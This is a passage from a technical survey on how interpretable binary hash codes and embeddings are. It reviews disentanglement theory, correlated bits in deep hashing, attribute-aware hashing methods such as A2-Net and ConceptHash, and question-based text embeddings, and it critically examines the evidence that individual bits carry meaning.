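Rotation is the simplest case of a general result by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor, such as an object's color, changes only one of its numbers. They prove that if at least two independent factors with a continuous distribution generate the data, there are infinitely many ways to recode the factors so that every new factor depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same.

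The argument is then similar to the one about XOR. A set of images could have come from the original factors or from the recoded ones. A method that learns only from the images can't determine which, and a representation that is disentangled for one set of factors must be entangled for the other. More data would not help, because both sets of factors produce exactly the same data. Rotating a round cloud of normally distributed data is the obvious example, but the theorem also covers factors spread evenly over a range, whose distribution a rotation alone would not preserve.

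The theorem does not apply directly to bits, which don't have continuous distributions. The XOR argument is the counterpart for bits, with a finite number of alternatives instead of infinitely many. Neither argument rules out recovering the original factors. A follow-up paper, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), points out that the theorem does not account for the structure that real data may have. A learning method might settle on the original factors because its built-in preferences happen to suit that structure.

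To find out how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods that encourage independent factors with six strength settings, 50 random starts and seven image collections. The images varied in known factors, such as an object's shape and position, so the researchers could check the learned numbers against those factors. The random start and the strength setting seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels. This suggests that some training runs may produce readable binary codes, but that identifying those runs would require checking the bits against known attributes.

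Each model in the study adds noise to its numbers during training. As the methods encouraged independence more strongly, the noisy numbers became less correlated, but the noise-free numbers, which people normally use afterwards, generally became more correlated. The exception was a method that penalizes correlation in the noise-free numbers directly. Binary codes can have a similar mismatch between the real numbers that training adjusts and the bits that search uses, as the first and third waves in spectral hashing do.

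### Attributes that overlap

The attributes so far have been independent, but real ones often aren't. Animals, for example, are more common outdoors than in kitchens. If two attributes are correlated, two independent bits can't match both perfectly.

How much they lose depends on whether the code uses real numbers or bits. Suppose the correlation between the attributes is ρ and the code should match both equally well. Two uncorrelated real-valued scores can each reach a correlation of at most

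½(√(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ))

with their attributes. This is about 0.95 when ρ is 0.6 and about 0.85 when ρ is 0.9, which seems a small price for removing the overlap.

Making bits uncorrelated weakens their match to the attributes much more than it does for real-valued scores, because a score can shift slightly on every item, while a bit either matches its attribute or doesn't. If the attributes and bits are all balanced, the average correlation between a bit and its attribute can be at most 1 − ρ/2. Balanced attributes with correlation ρ differ on a share (1 − ρ)/2 of the items, but uncorrelated balanced bits must differ on half. To make up the difference of ρ/2, the bits have to differ from their attributes on an average of at least ρ/4 of the items each.

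| Correlation between the attributes | Best equal match, real-valued scores | Best equal match, bits | Best match for one bit if the other is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Removing the overlap between bits can turn a readable bit into an unreadable one. Suppose half of all photographs show animals, half are outdoors, and the two attributes agree on 90% of photographs, a correlation of 0.8. Their XOR is 1 for animals indoors and other things outdoors. It is 1 for 10% of the animals and 10% of everything else, so it is independent of "animal" and, by the same reasoning, of "outdoors". Of the three ways to code the four groups with two bits, only the pair "animal" and "outdoors" overlaps. A method that requires independent bits without losing information must therefore replace one of these attributes with the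 XOR. People might learn to read the XOR as "unusual setting", but only if they knew what the usual setting was. Painsky and colleagues' search would also choose the XOR, since its entropy is 0.47 bits while each attribute has 1.

Avoiding correlation isn't always good for search either. Rastegari, Fakhraei and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing apples to apples in the evaluation of binary coding methods*, argue that codes should reflect the correlations in the data. In their example of a long, thin cloud of points, two cuts at right angles through the center give uncorrelated bits, but two separate cuts across its length keep neighbours together better, even though their bits are correlated. On a million internet images with 256-bit codes, random planes that didn't have to pass through the center gave better retrieval than ITQ and a version of spectral hashing, despite producing more correlated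 bits.

This doesn't prove that the correlation helped, because the random planes could also lie away from the center. ITQ did better with short codes, or when only the angles between embeddings counted. Still, the experiment suggests that long codes can work well without uncorrelated bits, so a designer who wants to keep two overlapping attributes readable may not have to give up search quality.

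### How correlated the bits of deep codes are

Bits in codes from deep networks can be far more correlated than the attributes would explain. In *On Trivial Solution and High Correlation Problems in Deep Supervised Hashing*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.92, ignoring sign, between the bits of a code trained on pairs of similar and dissimilar images. They then studied a method that learns from triplets, each with an image, a similar one and a dissimilar one. Using photographs of 50 animal species, they compared a single network with a combination of smaller ones that each supplied 16 bits.

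| Code length | Single network | Combined networks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.20 | – |
| 32 bits | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 64 bits | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| 96 bits | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 128 bits | 0.73 | 0.25 |

Two balanced bits with a correlation of 0.73 agree on about 87% of photographs, or disagree on that many if the correlation is −0.73. Someone trying to name all 128 bits of the single network would keep finding much the same split.

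Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the training goal. In its simplest form, the goal is a sum of scores, one per bit, each measuring how well that bit agrees on similar images and differs on dissimilar ones. The best split for one bit is therefore the best for all of them, and copying it to every position gives a perfect solution. In practice, the score usually stops increasing once dissimilar images are far enough apart. Copies are then no longer guaranteed to be best, but the trained bits are still highly correlated. With short codes, the random starting values are enough to keep the bits fairly different.

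The combined networks have lower correlations because of more variation of this kind. Each network trains on a random half of the training images, and the networks share only their early layers. Lengthening the code then helped more than it did with a single network. Between 32 and 128 bits, the combined networks' mean average precision on the animal photographs rose from 54.9% to 60.8%, while the single network's rose from 52.9% to 56.1%.

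Nothing in this procedure steers different bits towards different attributes. The bits differ because the networks saw different images and started from different weights. Splits without any meaning would be even less correlated. If a coin toss decided which of the 50 species got a 1 in each position, the average correlation would be about 0.11, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 for the combined networks. Guo and colleagues measured correlation and retrieval but did not ask people to name any bits, so the new bits may be no more readable than the near-copies they replaced.

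## Codes trained to find attributes without attribute labels

Some researchers have tried to design networks so that each bit, or each block of bits, matches an attribute. They work on fine-grained search, where the categories look alike, such as species of birds or models of aircraft. Training uses no attribute labels, only class labels or pairs of images marked as same class or different class.

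Wei, Shen and colleagues presented one such method, A2-Net, in *A2-NET* (2021) and extended it into A2-Net++ in *Attribute-Aware Deep Hashing with Self-Consistency for Large-Scale Fine-Grained Image Retrieval* (2023). The main test collection for both is CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, split about evenly between training and testing.

### What species labels reward

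Training on same-species pairs rewards a network for giving all photographs of a species the same code, so each bit tends to split the 200 species into two groups. A split by bill shape would satisfy this objective, but so would an arbitrary split, provided that the network can learn it and other bits separate the species it groups together. The LLC experiments with random class codes showed that deep networks can learn arbitrary splits quite well.

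The same training discourages attributes that vary within a species. Wei and colleagues list "male" and "female" among the attributes they would like codes to capture. But a black male red-winged blackbird and a streaky brown female are the same species, so a bit for "male" would make their codes differ when the training pushes them to be identical. A bit for "flying" would have the same problem. The training favors attributes that nearly all photographs of a species share, which can include the background, since people mostly photograph ducks on water.

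### How A2-Net gets from parts to bits

A2-Net passes an image through a convolutional network, which produces a grid of cells with a list of numbers for each cell. It then computes as many attention maps as the code has bits. Each map is a grid of weights that emphasizes some cells, perhaps those over a bird's head, and plays down the rest. For each map, the method weights the cells, processes them further and averages them, which gives one list of numbers for the emphasized region. It joins these lists, plus one for the whole image, into one long list **x**.

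A matrix **W** turns **x** into *k* numbers, one for each of the *k* bits. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and the sign of the result gives the bit. Wei and colleagues call these *k* numbers the attribute vector. They expect it to capture attributes because of a training term that requires the vector to rebuild **x**. If **X** holds the long lists for a batch of *n* images and **V** holds their squeezed attribute vectors, the term is

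‖**X** − **W**ᵀ**V**‖² + λ‖**WX** − **V**‖².

The first part is the rebuilding error, and the second keeps **V** close to the output of **W**. A decorrelation term,

‖**VV**ᵀ − n**I**‖²,

discourages any two positions from repeating each other. The last term compares the codes of image pairs with their same-species labels.

Rebuilding **x** encourages the attribute vector to keep information, but it does not give the individual numbers separate meanings. Suppose a rotation **R** blends the *k* numbers, so that **V** becomes **RV** and **W** becomes **RW**. The rebuilt features are then **W**ᵀ**R**ᵀ**RV**, which equals **W**ᵀ**V** because **R**ᵀ undoes the rotation. The rotation also leaves the rest of the formula unchanged, including the decorrelation term and the pair term, which compares codes only through their inner products. Only the need for values near −1 and 1 favors one set of *k*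 numbers over a blend of them. ITQ chooses its rotation by the same criterion, which is unrelated to attributes.

The decorrelation term also makes it harder for bits to match rare attributes. It uses plain products of the bit values instead of correlations, so it treats two independent bits as related if they usually have the same value. Two independent bits that are each 1 for 5% of the images agree on 90.5% of them, and the term penalizes this heavily. It therefore pushes most bits towards being 1 for about half the images.

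### Pictures for single bits

To show that the bits match attributes, Wei and colleagues picked bits at random and displayed images retrieved with each one. They describe one column of images as "yellow birds in the forest" and others as double-winged aircraft and noodle-like food. In the abstract of the 2021 paper, they say that quantitative results demonstrate the correspondence between codes and properties, but the only numbers in the paper are retrieval scores.

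Choosing the bits at random rules out showing only the best ones. However, a bit that is 1 for half of the test photographs of birds selects about 2,900 of them, and the paper doesn't explain how the handful shown were chosen. If they had the largest values before the sign was taken, they would probably resemble each other whatever the bit meant, as BERT's most extreme sentences did along random directions. The researchers also chose the descriptions after seeing the pictures.

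The descriptions are also narrow. One column for A2-Net++ shows "birds with black and white head in water". If that description fits 3% of the photographs and the bit is 1 for half of all the photographs, the phi correlation between the description and the bit can't exceed 0.18. The description might fit every photograph in the column and still be wrong for nearly all the others where the bit is 1.

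### A digit that stands in for a photograph

Besides recovering the list **x**, A2-Net++ has to reconstruct the original image, both from **x** and from the version of **x** that the attribute vector produces. Wei and colleagues added this to counter simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the easiest pattern that predicts the labels and ignore harder ones.

They demonstrated the bias with images that stack a handwritten digit on a small photograph. Each of the ten classes always pairs the same digit with the same kind of object, so either half is enough to identify the class. An ordinary 48-bit hashing network reached a mean average precision of 99.7% on the stacked images and 99.5% on the digits alone, but only 21.3% on the photographs alone. A2-Net raised the score on photographs alone to 23.5%, and A2-Net++ raised it to 29.4%.

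This can lead people to misname bits. Suppose one class combines the digit 8 with ships. People who saw a bit select that class might call it "ship", and the name would be right for every new stacked image, even though the bit depended almost entirely on the digit. Species labels can cause the same confusion. If every species in the collection with a red head also has a dark back, a bit that seems to mean "red head" may respond to the dark back instead. In the experiment, image reconstruction reduced the problem, but most of it remained.

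### The attribute score for A2-Net++

The 2023 paper does include a quantitative test of attributes. It uses a collection of about 450,000 clothing photographs from online shops and 90,000 taken by customers. Each image has labels in five to nine categories of attribute, with more than a hundred possible values in total. The system searches with a query image, and each of the top 20 results gets a relevance score, which is the share of the query's attributes that the result matches. The scores then go into a standard measure called NDCG:

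NDCG = (1/Z) Σⱼ (2^rel(j) − 1) / log(j + 1),

where rel(*j*) is the relevance of the result in position *j* and *Z* is a scaling constant. If a query has five attributes and the first result matches three, its relevance is 0.6 and it adds 0.52 before scaling, compared with 1 for a full match. The same image in third place would add half as much.

The next table compares these scores with the ordinary retrieval precision of 48-bit codes on the same collection. DPSH is the method of Li and colleagues. SDH, HashNet and ADSH are other general methods that learn from labels, and ExchNet is an earlier method for look-alike categories.

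| Method | Attribute score (NDCG) | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ITQ | 0.296 | 33.9% |
| SDH | 0.308 | 34.3% |
| DPSH | 0.319 | 34.2% |
| HashNet | 0.337 | 34.5% |
| ADSH | 0.342 | 36.3% |
| ExchNet | 0.374 | 38.2% |
| A2-Net | 0.396 | 39.0% |
| A2-Net++ | 0.405 | 39.3% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that their codes have "strong explicit semantic meaning", but their score provides little evidence about single bits, because it measures whether the search results resemble the query, and those results depend on the whole code. The two 4-bit codes for a horse, a zebra, a cat and a tiger from the first section would get identical scores, although only one code has a bit for "striped". ExchNet scores 0.374, close to A2-Net, although Wei and colleagues write that its bits lack any semantics. The attribute scores also rank the eight methods in the same order as retrieval precision, except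 that SDH and DPSH swap places. The scores do show that better search codes return clothes with more shared attributes.

### One query per bit

A2-Net has as many attention maps as bits, but no map belongs to a particular bit, because **W** combines all the regions. *Learning Attribute-Aware Hash Codes for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval via Query Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each bit its own attention weights over the image. The network learns one query per bit, a list of 384 numbers that starts out random. A step called cross-attention compares the query with the features at every position in the image, turns the matches into weights, and takes a weighted average of the features. The network then compresses this average to a single number, whose sign is the bit.

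The labels again record only whether two images belong to the same class. The codes consist of −1s and 1s. Training pushes the dot product of two codes, divided by the code length, towards 1 for images of the same class and 0 for images of different classes, so codes for different species should differ in exactly half of their positions.

Short codes can't meet this goal. At most 12 codes of 12 bits can all be at distance 6 from one another, and there are 200 species. Wang and colleagues use a known bound to measure how far short the codes must fall. For *C* classes and *n* numbers per code, at least one pair of classes has a similarity (the cosine of the angle between their codes, ignoring sign) of at least

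√[(C − n) / (n(C − 1))].

With 200 species this is 0.28 for 12 numbers, 0.13 for 48 and 0.07 for 96.

Their solution is an auxiliary branch used only during training. It cuts each query into equal pieces and rotates their order to make more queries, which pass through the same network. For a 12-bit code, eight versions of each query give 96 outputs, and training applies the pair labels to all of them together. After training, the system keeps only the 12 original outputs. On the bird images, this raised the mean average precision of 12-bit codes from 33.3% to 72.2%.

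On CUB-200-2011, the gain is largest for short codes. All the methods in the table use a pretrained ResNet-50.

| Method | 12 bits | 24 bits | 32 bits | 48 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITQ | 6.8% | 9.4% | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| A2-Net | 33.8% | 61.0% | 71.6% | 77.3% |
| A2-Net++ | 37.8% | 71.7% | 78.4% | 82.7% |
| Query method | 72.2% | 81.4% | 82.2% | 84.0% |

This improvement doesn't require more readable bits, because the auxiliary branch makes it easier to separate many classes with few numbers, whatever those numbers stand for. *Characteristics Matching Based Hash Codes Generation for Efficient Fine grained Image* (2024), which aims for accuracy and efficiency, reached 80.3% with 12 bits in a version that Wang and colleagues included in their appendix. Their own method reached 80.8% when they added a classification task to its training, as *Characteristics Matching* does.

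Wang and colleagues rely on the same kind of display as A2-Net to show what the bits mean. They describe columns of images retrieved by random single bits as "red birds", "long beak" and "fried eggs", and they show maps of the regions that different queries emphasize. They also report that the 12 trained queries are clearly distinct from one another, but this can't show that the queries found different attributes, because random lists of 384 numbers are distinct too, with a typical similarity of only about 0.05. Correlations between the resulting bits would be more informative.

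Biplanes appear as a pictured example in both A2-Net papers and here, although the query method is built quite differently. Perhaps training on these aircraft often produces a bit for biplanes, or perhaps biplanes are easy to recognize, so people notice them in any column of pictures that has a few. Comparing all the aircraft with value 1 on each of these bits to all those with value 0 would show which explanation is right.

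### Blocks tied to body parts

Ng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ConceptHash* that A2-Net's bits are hard to interpret because each comes from a mixture of local and global features. A2-Net's formula supports this, since each of its numbers is a weighted sum over every region's features plus those of the whole image. An attention map centered on the head therefore doesn't show which bits depend on the head. Wang and colleagues avoid this particular problem by giving each bit its own query.

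ConceptHash ties meaning to sub-codes, which are blocks of several bits read together, rather than to single bits. It uses a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information among all of them through many layers. The network also receives a few learned inputs called concept tokens. Each token gathers information from the patches, and its final state produces one sub-code. The sub-codes joined together form the full code.

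Species names can help to arrange the codes. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns a phrase such as "a photo of a [species name]" into a list of numbers. A learned projection converts this list into a target code for the species, and training pulls each photograph's code towards its target. CLIP tends to give related names similar lists, so related species tend to get similar targets. With 16-bit codes on the birds, precision was 83.5% with targets from language, 81.6% with targets learned from the class labels alone and 77.0% with random targets.

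Two further training terms act on the tokens. One penalizes overlap between their attention maps, so that the maps spread out over the bird. The other requires each token to predict the species by itself, which Ng and colleagues include to make the concepts more useful for telling classes apart. This second term may make the tokens' meanings less separate. If two species have identical heads but different wings, the head token can distinguish them only if it also carries information about the wings.

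To make the comparison fair, the researchers used the same CLIP image encoder for every method. The table shows mean average precision on the birds. OrthoHash is a general method that is not designed to give bits a meaning.

| Method | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITQ | 7.8% | 11.5% | 15.4% |
| A2-Net | 69.0% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| OrthoHash | 75.4% | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| ConceptHash | 83.5% | 85.3% | 85.5% |

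ConceptHash also did best when any bird from the query's family counted as a correct result, with 60.5% at 16 bits against 45.6% for A2-Net. Ng and colleagues take this as a sign that the codes capture semantic information, which is reasonable for the codes as a whole. But related species can have similar codes without any bit or block that means "gull", as with LLC's tree of classes.

The pictures of sub-codes come from a much smaller code, with three tokens of two bits each. Crops of the regions that each token emphasized show the head, body and wings of birds, and the headlights, windows, wheels and grilles of cars. This code has only 64 possible values, so it could not separate all 200 species. When the researchers used more tokens, the attention maps scattered over the image, which they list as a limitation. They also note that people still have to inspect each concept to identify it.

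Unlike the other two groups, they measured part of the claim, using labeled positions of body parts to test how well the attention maps locate those parts. The figures are normalized distances, so lower is better.

| Method | CUB-001 | CUB-002 | CUB-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2-Net | 34.0% | 37.7% | 34.4% |
| ConceptHash | 25.2% | 27.3% | 19.3% |

The three columns are the collection's first three species, all albatrosses, so the test covers a small and rather uniform sample. It still measures the method against labels that people made independently of it. However, it measures where the attention falls, not the values of the bits.

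### Whether location reveals meaning

Even if each sub-code were perfectly localized to one part of a bird, most of its meaning would remain unknown. A head has a bill shape, a crown color, an eye color and perhaps a stripe. If a 64-bit code has four tokens, each sub-code has 16 bits and 65,536 possible values. Knowing that a sub-code describes the head doesn't show which bit encodes bill shape, or whether any single bit does, because the bits in a sub-code can blend attributes just as they can in an ordinary code.

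A feature's location can also mislead readers about what it describes. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that a transformer computes for one body part describe that part. They trained simple classifiers to predict labeled attributes, such as wing color, from the features of one part at a time, then calculated how much better each attribute was predicted from the part it belonged to than from the other parts.

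They ran the test in two ways. In late masking, the whole image goes through the network, and one region's features are averaged at the end. In early masking, the network blocks information from passing between parts from the first layer onwards, so the head's features can depend only on the head. The table gives the right part's advantage in percentage points of mean average precision.

| Network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
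|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.5 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 27.2 |
| DINOv3 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 26.6 |

With late masking, the wrong part was almost as informative as the right one. On faces, most of the right part's advantage disappeared once the parts could exchange information. The effect is smaller on birds because their parts are related. Someone who sees only a bird's head can often guess the color of its wings, and this overlap would remain even if the network kept the parts completely separate.

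Aniraj and colleagues did not test hashing methods, but their result seriously weakens arguments from attention maps. ConceptHash builds on a CLIP transformer in which patches and tokens exchange information at every layer, and its loss term for spreading out attention applies only to the last layer. By then, the patches over the head can already contain information about the wings. The query method also mixes positions in a layer before its queries. In both methods, an attention map focused on the head shows where the network collected information in one step, not where that information came from.

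A direct check would be to change the color of a bird's wings in a photograph and see whether the sub-code for the head changes. Another would be to hide everything except the head, although removing most of the bird may affect the network's output for other reasons. Aniraj and colleagues also suggest keeping the parts separate by design, by finding them first and then processing each one in isolation, which roughly doubles the computation. Their version uses attribute labels to find the parts, but a hashing method could isolate parts found without those labels.

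Some recent work on accuracy is moving away from interpretable bits. *RFHNet* (2026), a method for searching food photographs, argues that most earlier methods join features directly and overlook the relations between them, so it uses attention to combine the features before computing the code. This may well improve retrieval, but it makes individual bits harder to trace back to one part of the image.

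### A test that existing labels allow

Researchers could test single bits without collecting new labels. CUB-200-2011, which all these methods used for retrieval, comes with 312 yes/no attributes, such as a hooked bill or blue wings, each linked to a body part. A 48-bit code gives 14,976 bit-attribute pairs, and calculating phi for all of them on the test photographs would take seconds.

The baseline would again come from shuffling attributes between whole classes, in this case species. With only 200 species, the best match among 312 attributes would correlate with a typical bit at around 0.2 by chance. Comparing the code with an ITQ code and a code with random targets for the species, both built on the same network, would show how much of any match comes from the special design.

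The same labels could be used to test whether ConceptHash's sub-codes correspond to parts. If they do, the head sub-code should predict head attributes better than the wing sub-code does, and the difference should be larger than that between two sub-codes of the same length made from random bits of the full code.

The names people give to bits would also need to be tested on unfamiliar birds. One could train a code on 100 species, have people name its bits from photographs of those species, and ask other people to use the names to predict the bits for the remaining 100. A bit that only separates two arbitrary lists of species would fail this test, even if it works well for search.

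## Codes whose bits are named in advance

Designers can decide what each bit should mean before computing any codes, instead of training a code and looking for attributes in it afterwards. Each bit can stand for an attribute that people have labeled or a yes/no question that a language model answers. This removes the need to guess a bit's name, but someone still has to check that the bit's values match it.

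### Images with labeled attributes

The simplest method trains one classifier per attribute and uses its yes/no output as a bit. Such a code is readable, but it can't separate items that share all the listed attributes, such as two bearded men with glasses. A face-search method from 2015 therefore trained a single binary code on people's identities as well as their facial attributes, so it could both find a person and predict attributes. This puts attribute information into the code as a whole, but not necessarily into individual bits.

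In *DeepSSH*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to person re-identification, the task of finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. They trained a network on identity and attribute labels, then trained a decoder that turns chosen attributes into a partial code. A user without a photograph can describe the person, fully or partially, and the system looks for images whose codes match the partial code. Zhao and colleagues tested searches with different numbers of attributes on Market-1501, a collection of pedestrian photographs.

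The DeepSSH paper concludes that the code has semantic meaning and reports that it retrieves about as well as other hashing methods for the task. Successful searches by description would show that the code contains the attributes, but not that each attribute has its own bit. If each did, a list of bit positions could replace the decoder. The natural unit of meaning in DeepSSH is therefore the sub-code. Testing single bits would require comparing each one with the attribute labels.

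### Answers as bits

For texts, a language model can supply the labels. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, introduced QA-Emb, which asks a language model a fixed list of yes/no questions about each text and records the answers as 1s and 0s. Here is a made-up example with two documents:

- A: "The city council voted to close the swimming pool, saving $2 million a year."
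- B: "A swimmer won $2 million after setting a world record."

| Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Does it mention swimming? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it mention an amount of money? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it report a decision by a public body? | 1 | 0 |
| Does it report a sporting result? | 0 | 1 |

The codes are 1110 and 1101, and their Hamming distance is 2. Researchers usually compare such codes by cosine similarity, which for 0s and 1s is the number of shared 1s divided by the square root of the product of the number of 1s in each code. Here it is 2/√(3 × 3) = 0.67. The similarity comes from the two shared 1s, which are yes answers because both texts mention swimming and money.

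Unlike Hamming distance, cosine similarity depends on the wording of the questions. If the last question were "Does it report something other than a sporting result?", the codes would be 1111 and 1100. The distance would still be 2, but the cosine similarity would rise to 0.71, even though the question draws the same distinction.

### Writing the questions

Benara and colleagues predicted brain activity in three people who listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. They used six prompts to get 674 questions from GPT-4. Some prompts asked it to use its knowledge of neuroscience, and others showed it examples from the stories. They then used a standard statistical method to remove questions that added little to the predictions. For one participant, 29 questions slightly outperformed an older interpretable method with 985 features (a correlation with measured activity of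 0.122, compared with 0.118).

A general search system has no single quantity to predict, so it needs another way to choose questions. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, argue that questions written from a few examples are often too generic, and that many get a yes for most texts. Their method, CQG-MBQA, first groups a large collection of texts into clusters of similar ones. For each cluster, it shows a language model some texts from that cluster, some from neighboring clusters and some from elsewhere, and asks it to write questions that get a yes only for the texts from that cluster.

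In the illustration, one group contains the whale and the dolphin. The answer to "Does it live in water?" is also yes for sharks, and the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is also yes for giraffes. Among the grouped animals, the answer to a question about echolocation is yes only for the whale and the dolphin. It would also be yes for bats, but they were in none of the groups.

The method then tests each question on new texts and gives it the score

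quality = (share of yes answers inside the cluster) − (share of yes answers outside it).

The method keeps high-scoring questions and drops near-duplicates. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that scores each question on five texts from inside the cluster and five from outside. With so few texts, the score can't separate narrow questions from moderately broad ones very well, because a question that gets a yes for 10% of outside texts has a 59% chance of getting no yeses among five.

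### Making the answers cheap

Sun and colleagues estimated that having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO, a standard search collection, would cost $244,551, even with 20 questions per prompt. They instead had a language model answer each question for about 1,000 texts, then trained a small classifier for each question to imitate the answers. The classifiers all use the same ordinary embedding, computed once per text. This reduced the estimated cost to $41.

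The classifiers matched 96% of the language model's answers. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the answer was yes, because agreement can be misleadingly high when one answer is rare. In Benara and colleagues' system, a single small model that answered all 674 questions at once matched 88.5%.

Each of these classifiers divides the embedding space in two, as a plane would, although its boundary can be curved. The bit is the output of a classifier trained on answers to the question. If the embeddings of "the drug works" and "the drug doesn't work" are nearly the same, a bit named "Does it report a successful treatment?" will be unreliable however clear the question is.

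### How many questions a code needs

Oda and colleagues made questions at four levels of detail by repeatedly dividing the clusters into smaller ones. The next table compares their codes with AnglE, an ordinary embedding of the kind the classifiers take as input, and with BM25 keyword matching. The similarity score is the rank correlation with human ratings of sentence pairs, the clustering score measures how well automatically formed groups match known topics, and the retrieval score is NDCG for the top ten results. All scores are averages over several collections, multiplied by 100.

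| Method | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 questions | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| 861 questions | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| 3,462 questions | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 13,914 questions | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| AnglE | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| BM25 | – | – | 43.2 |

Performance on similarity improves little after about 3,000 questions, which is also where Sun and colleagues' scores levelled off. Retrieval is still improving at 13,914 questions, probably because finding a particular passage among thousands depends on details that few questions cover.

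Most of the large gap in retrieval seems to come from restricting the bits to these questions, rather than from using bits instead of real numbers. With 13,914 random planes through the same embedding, a system could estimate a 60-degree angle between two texts to within about 0.7 degrees, so its results should be close to AnglE's. Breuer's codes, whose bits have no names, also beat BM25. The questions also overlap, as attributes often do, so thousands of them carry much less information than the same number of independent bits.

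Codes made of real numbers can stay partly interpretable while losing less accuracy. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) describes each text by its similarity to 500 sample texts, called anchors. It scored 82.8 on similarity and 46.7 on retrieval, against 77.6 and about 30 for the original CQG-MBQA with 9,614 questions. Each code takes up 16,000 bits (500 numbers of 32 bits), but a version with 200 anchors (6,400 bits) still scored 82.0 on similarity. Anchors are harder to read than questions, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In one example from a later paper on medical texts, a note about a patient with lung cancer got one of its highest values for an anchor about the star sign Cancer.

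When only a few questions are used, broad ones can be more useful than specific ones. Oda and colleagues compared equal numbers of questions from different levels. When a bit became 1 only if the classifier gave yes a probability above 0.7, the broad questions did better on similarity, because the answer to most specific questions was no for nearly every text. With a threshold of 0.3, there was little difference.

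A code can have readable bits and still be hard to read as a whole. In Sun and colleagues' similarity tests, two texts shared an average of 449 yes answers, so a full explanation of a similarity score would list 449 questions on average. Oda and colleagues shorten such lists by replacing specific questions with broader ones from the level above. For most pairs of levels, a language model judged that at least two thirds of the specific questions implied their replacements. Replacements that aren't implied can mislead readers. In one example, the system replaces a question about a "clinical or educational context" with one about physical or anatomical concepts, but a history lesson has an educational context without any anatomy.

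### Bits that don't follow their questions

Language models sometimes answer questions wrong in a systematic way. When Benara and colleagues tested several models on 54 sets of labeled texts, accuracy was lowest for "Is the input about math research?", at close to the 50% expected from guessing. The texts whose correct answer was no came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered yes for most of them. A bit with this name would mean something like "contains a lot of mathematics".

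The classifiers can add errors of their own. Oda and colleagues show the answers for a short search query, "what level is blood pressure too low". Their system answered yes to "Is there a clear intent to explain a concept or process?", although the query is a request for an explanation. It also classified the query as likely to be used in academic settings or coursework. Both answers might be right for a typical article about blood pressure, and the query's embedding is probably close to those of such articles.

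Choosing the threshold that gives the best search results makes the bits' names less accurate. Results on all three kinds of task were best with a threshold of about 0.3, which turns a bit on even when the classifier gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". Oda and colleagues warn that low thresholds can produce a "yes" where a person would say "no".

For *QIME*, a system for medical texts, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated 8,855 questions with the help of a medical ontology, a structured list of medical concepts. One version of the system answers the questions with trained classifiers. The other compares the embedding of a text with the embedding of each question and sets the bits for the 256 most similar questions to 1, without answering any of them. A refinement of this second version avoids choosing questions that are too alike.

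| Method | Average retrieval score, medical texts |
|---|---|
| CQG-MBQA | 26.4 |
| QIME with classifiers | 32.2 |
| QIME with the 256 most similar questions | 38.0 |
| The same, avoiding similar questions | 41.1 |
| MedEmbed, an ordinary embedding | 49.4 |

Search improved when the bits no longer recorded answers to the questions. But a 1 for "Does the text describe adverse drug reactions?" now means only that the question resembles the text more than most questions do, so a report that a drug caused no adverse reactions might well get a 1. The top-rated question for the lung cancer note was "Is there a focus on pain control in terminally ill or cancer patients?" The note mentions cancer and chest pain but not pain control. Every text gets exactly 256 ones, whether it is a title or a long abstract.

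### Values that carry more than their names

Even a value that predicts its concept well can contain other information. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in concept bottleneck models, which *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes as two models in a row. The first predicts named concepts, such as "striped", from an input. The second predicts the input's class, such as "zebra", from the concept values alone. If the second model used only information about the named concepts, people could understand its decision by reading the concept values.

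The concept values are often probabilities, or soft values. Suppose the first model gives tigers a probability of 0.95 for "striped" and zebras 0.85. Both values correctly indicate stripes, but the second model can use the difference to distinguish tigers from zebras. This effect, called leakage, can let a model classify accurately even with concepts unrelated to the classes.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that soft values ĉ add about the class *y* when the hard values *c*, which are only 0 or 1, are already known:

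I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the class. If half the striped animals are tigers and half are zebras, knowing that an animal is striped leaves one bit of uncertainty. The soft values in the example remove that bit, so the leakage for striped animals is one bit. Rounding 0.95 and 0.85 to 1 removes this leakage.

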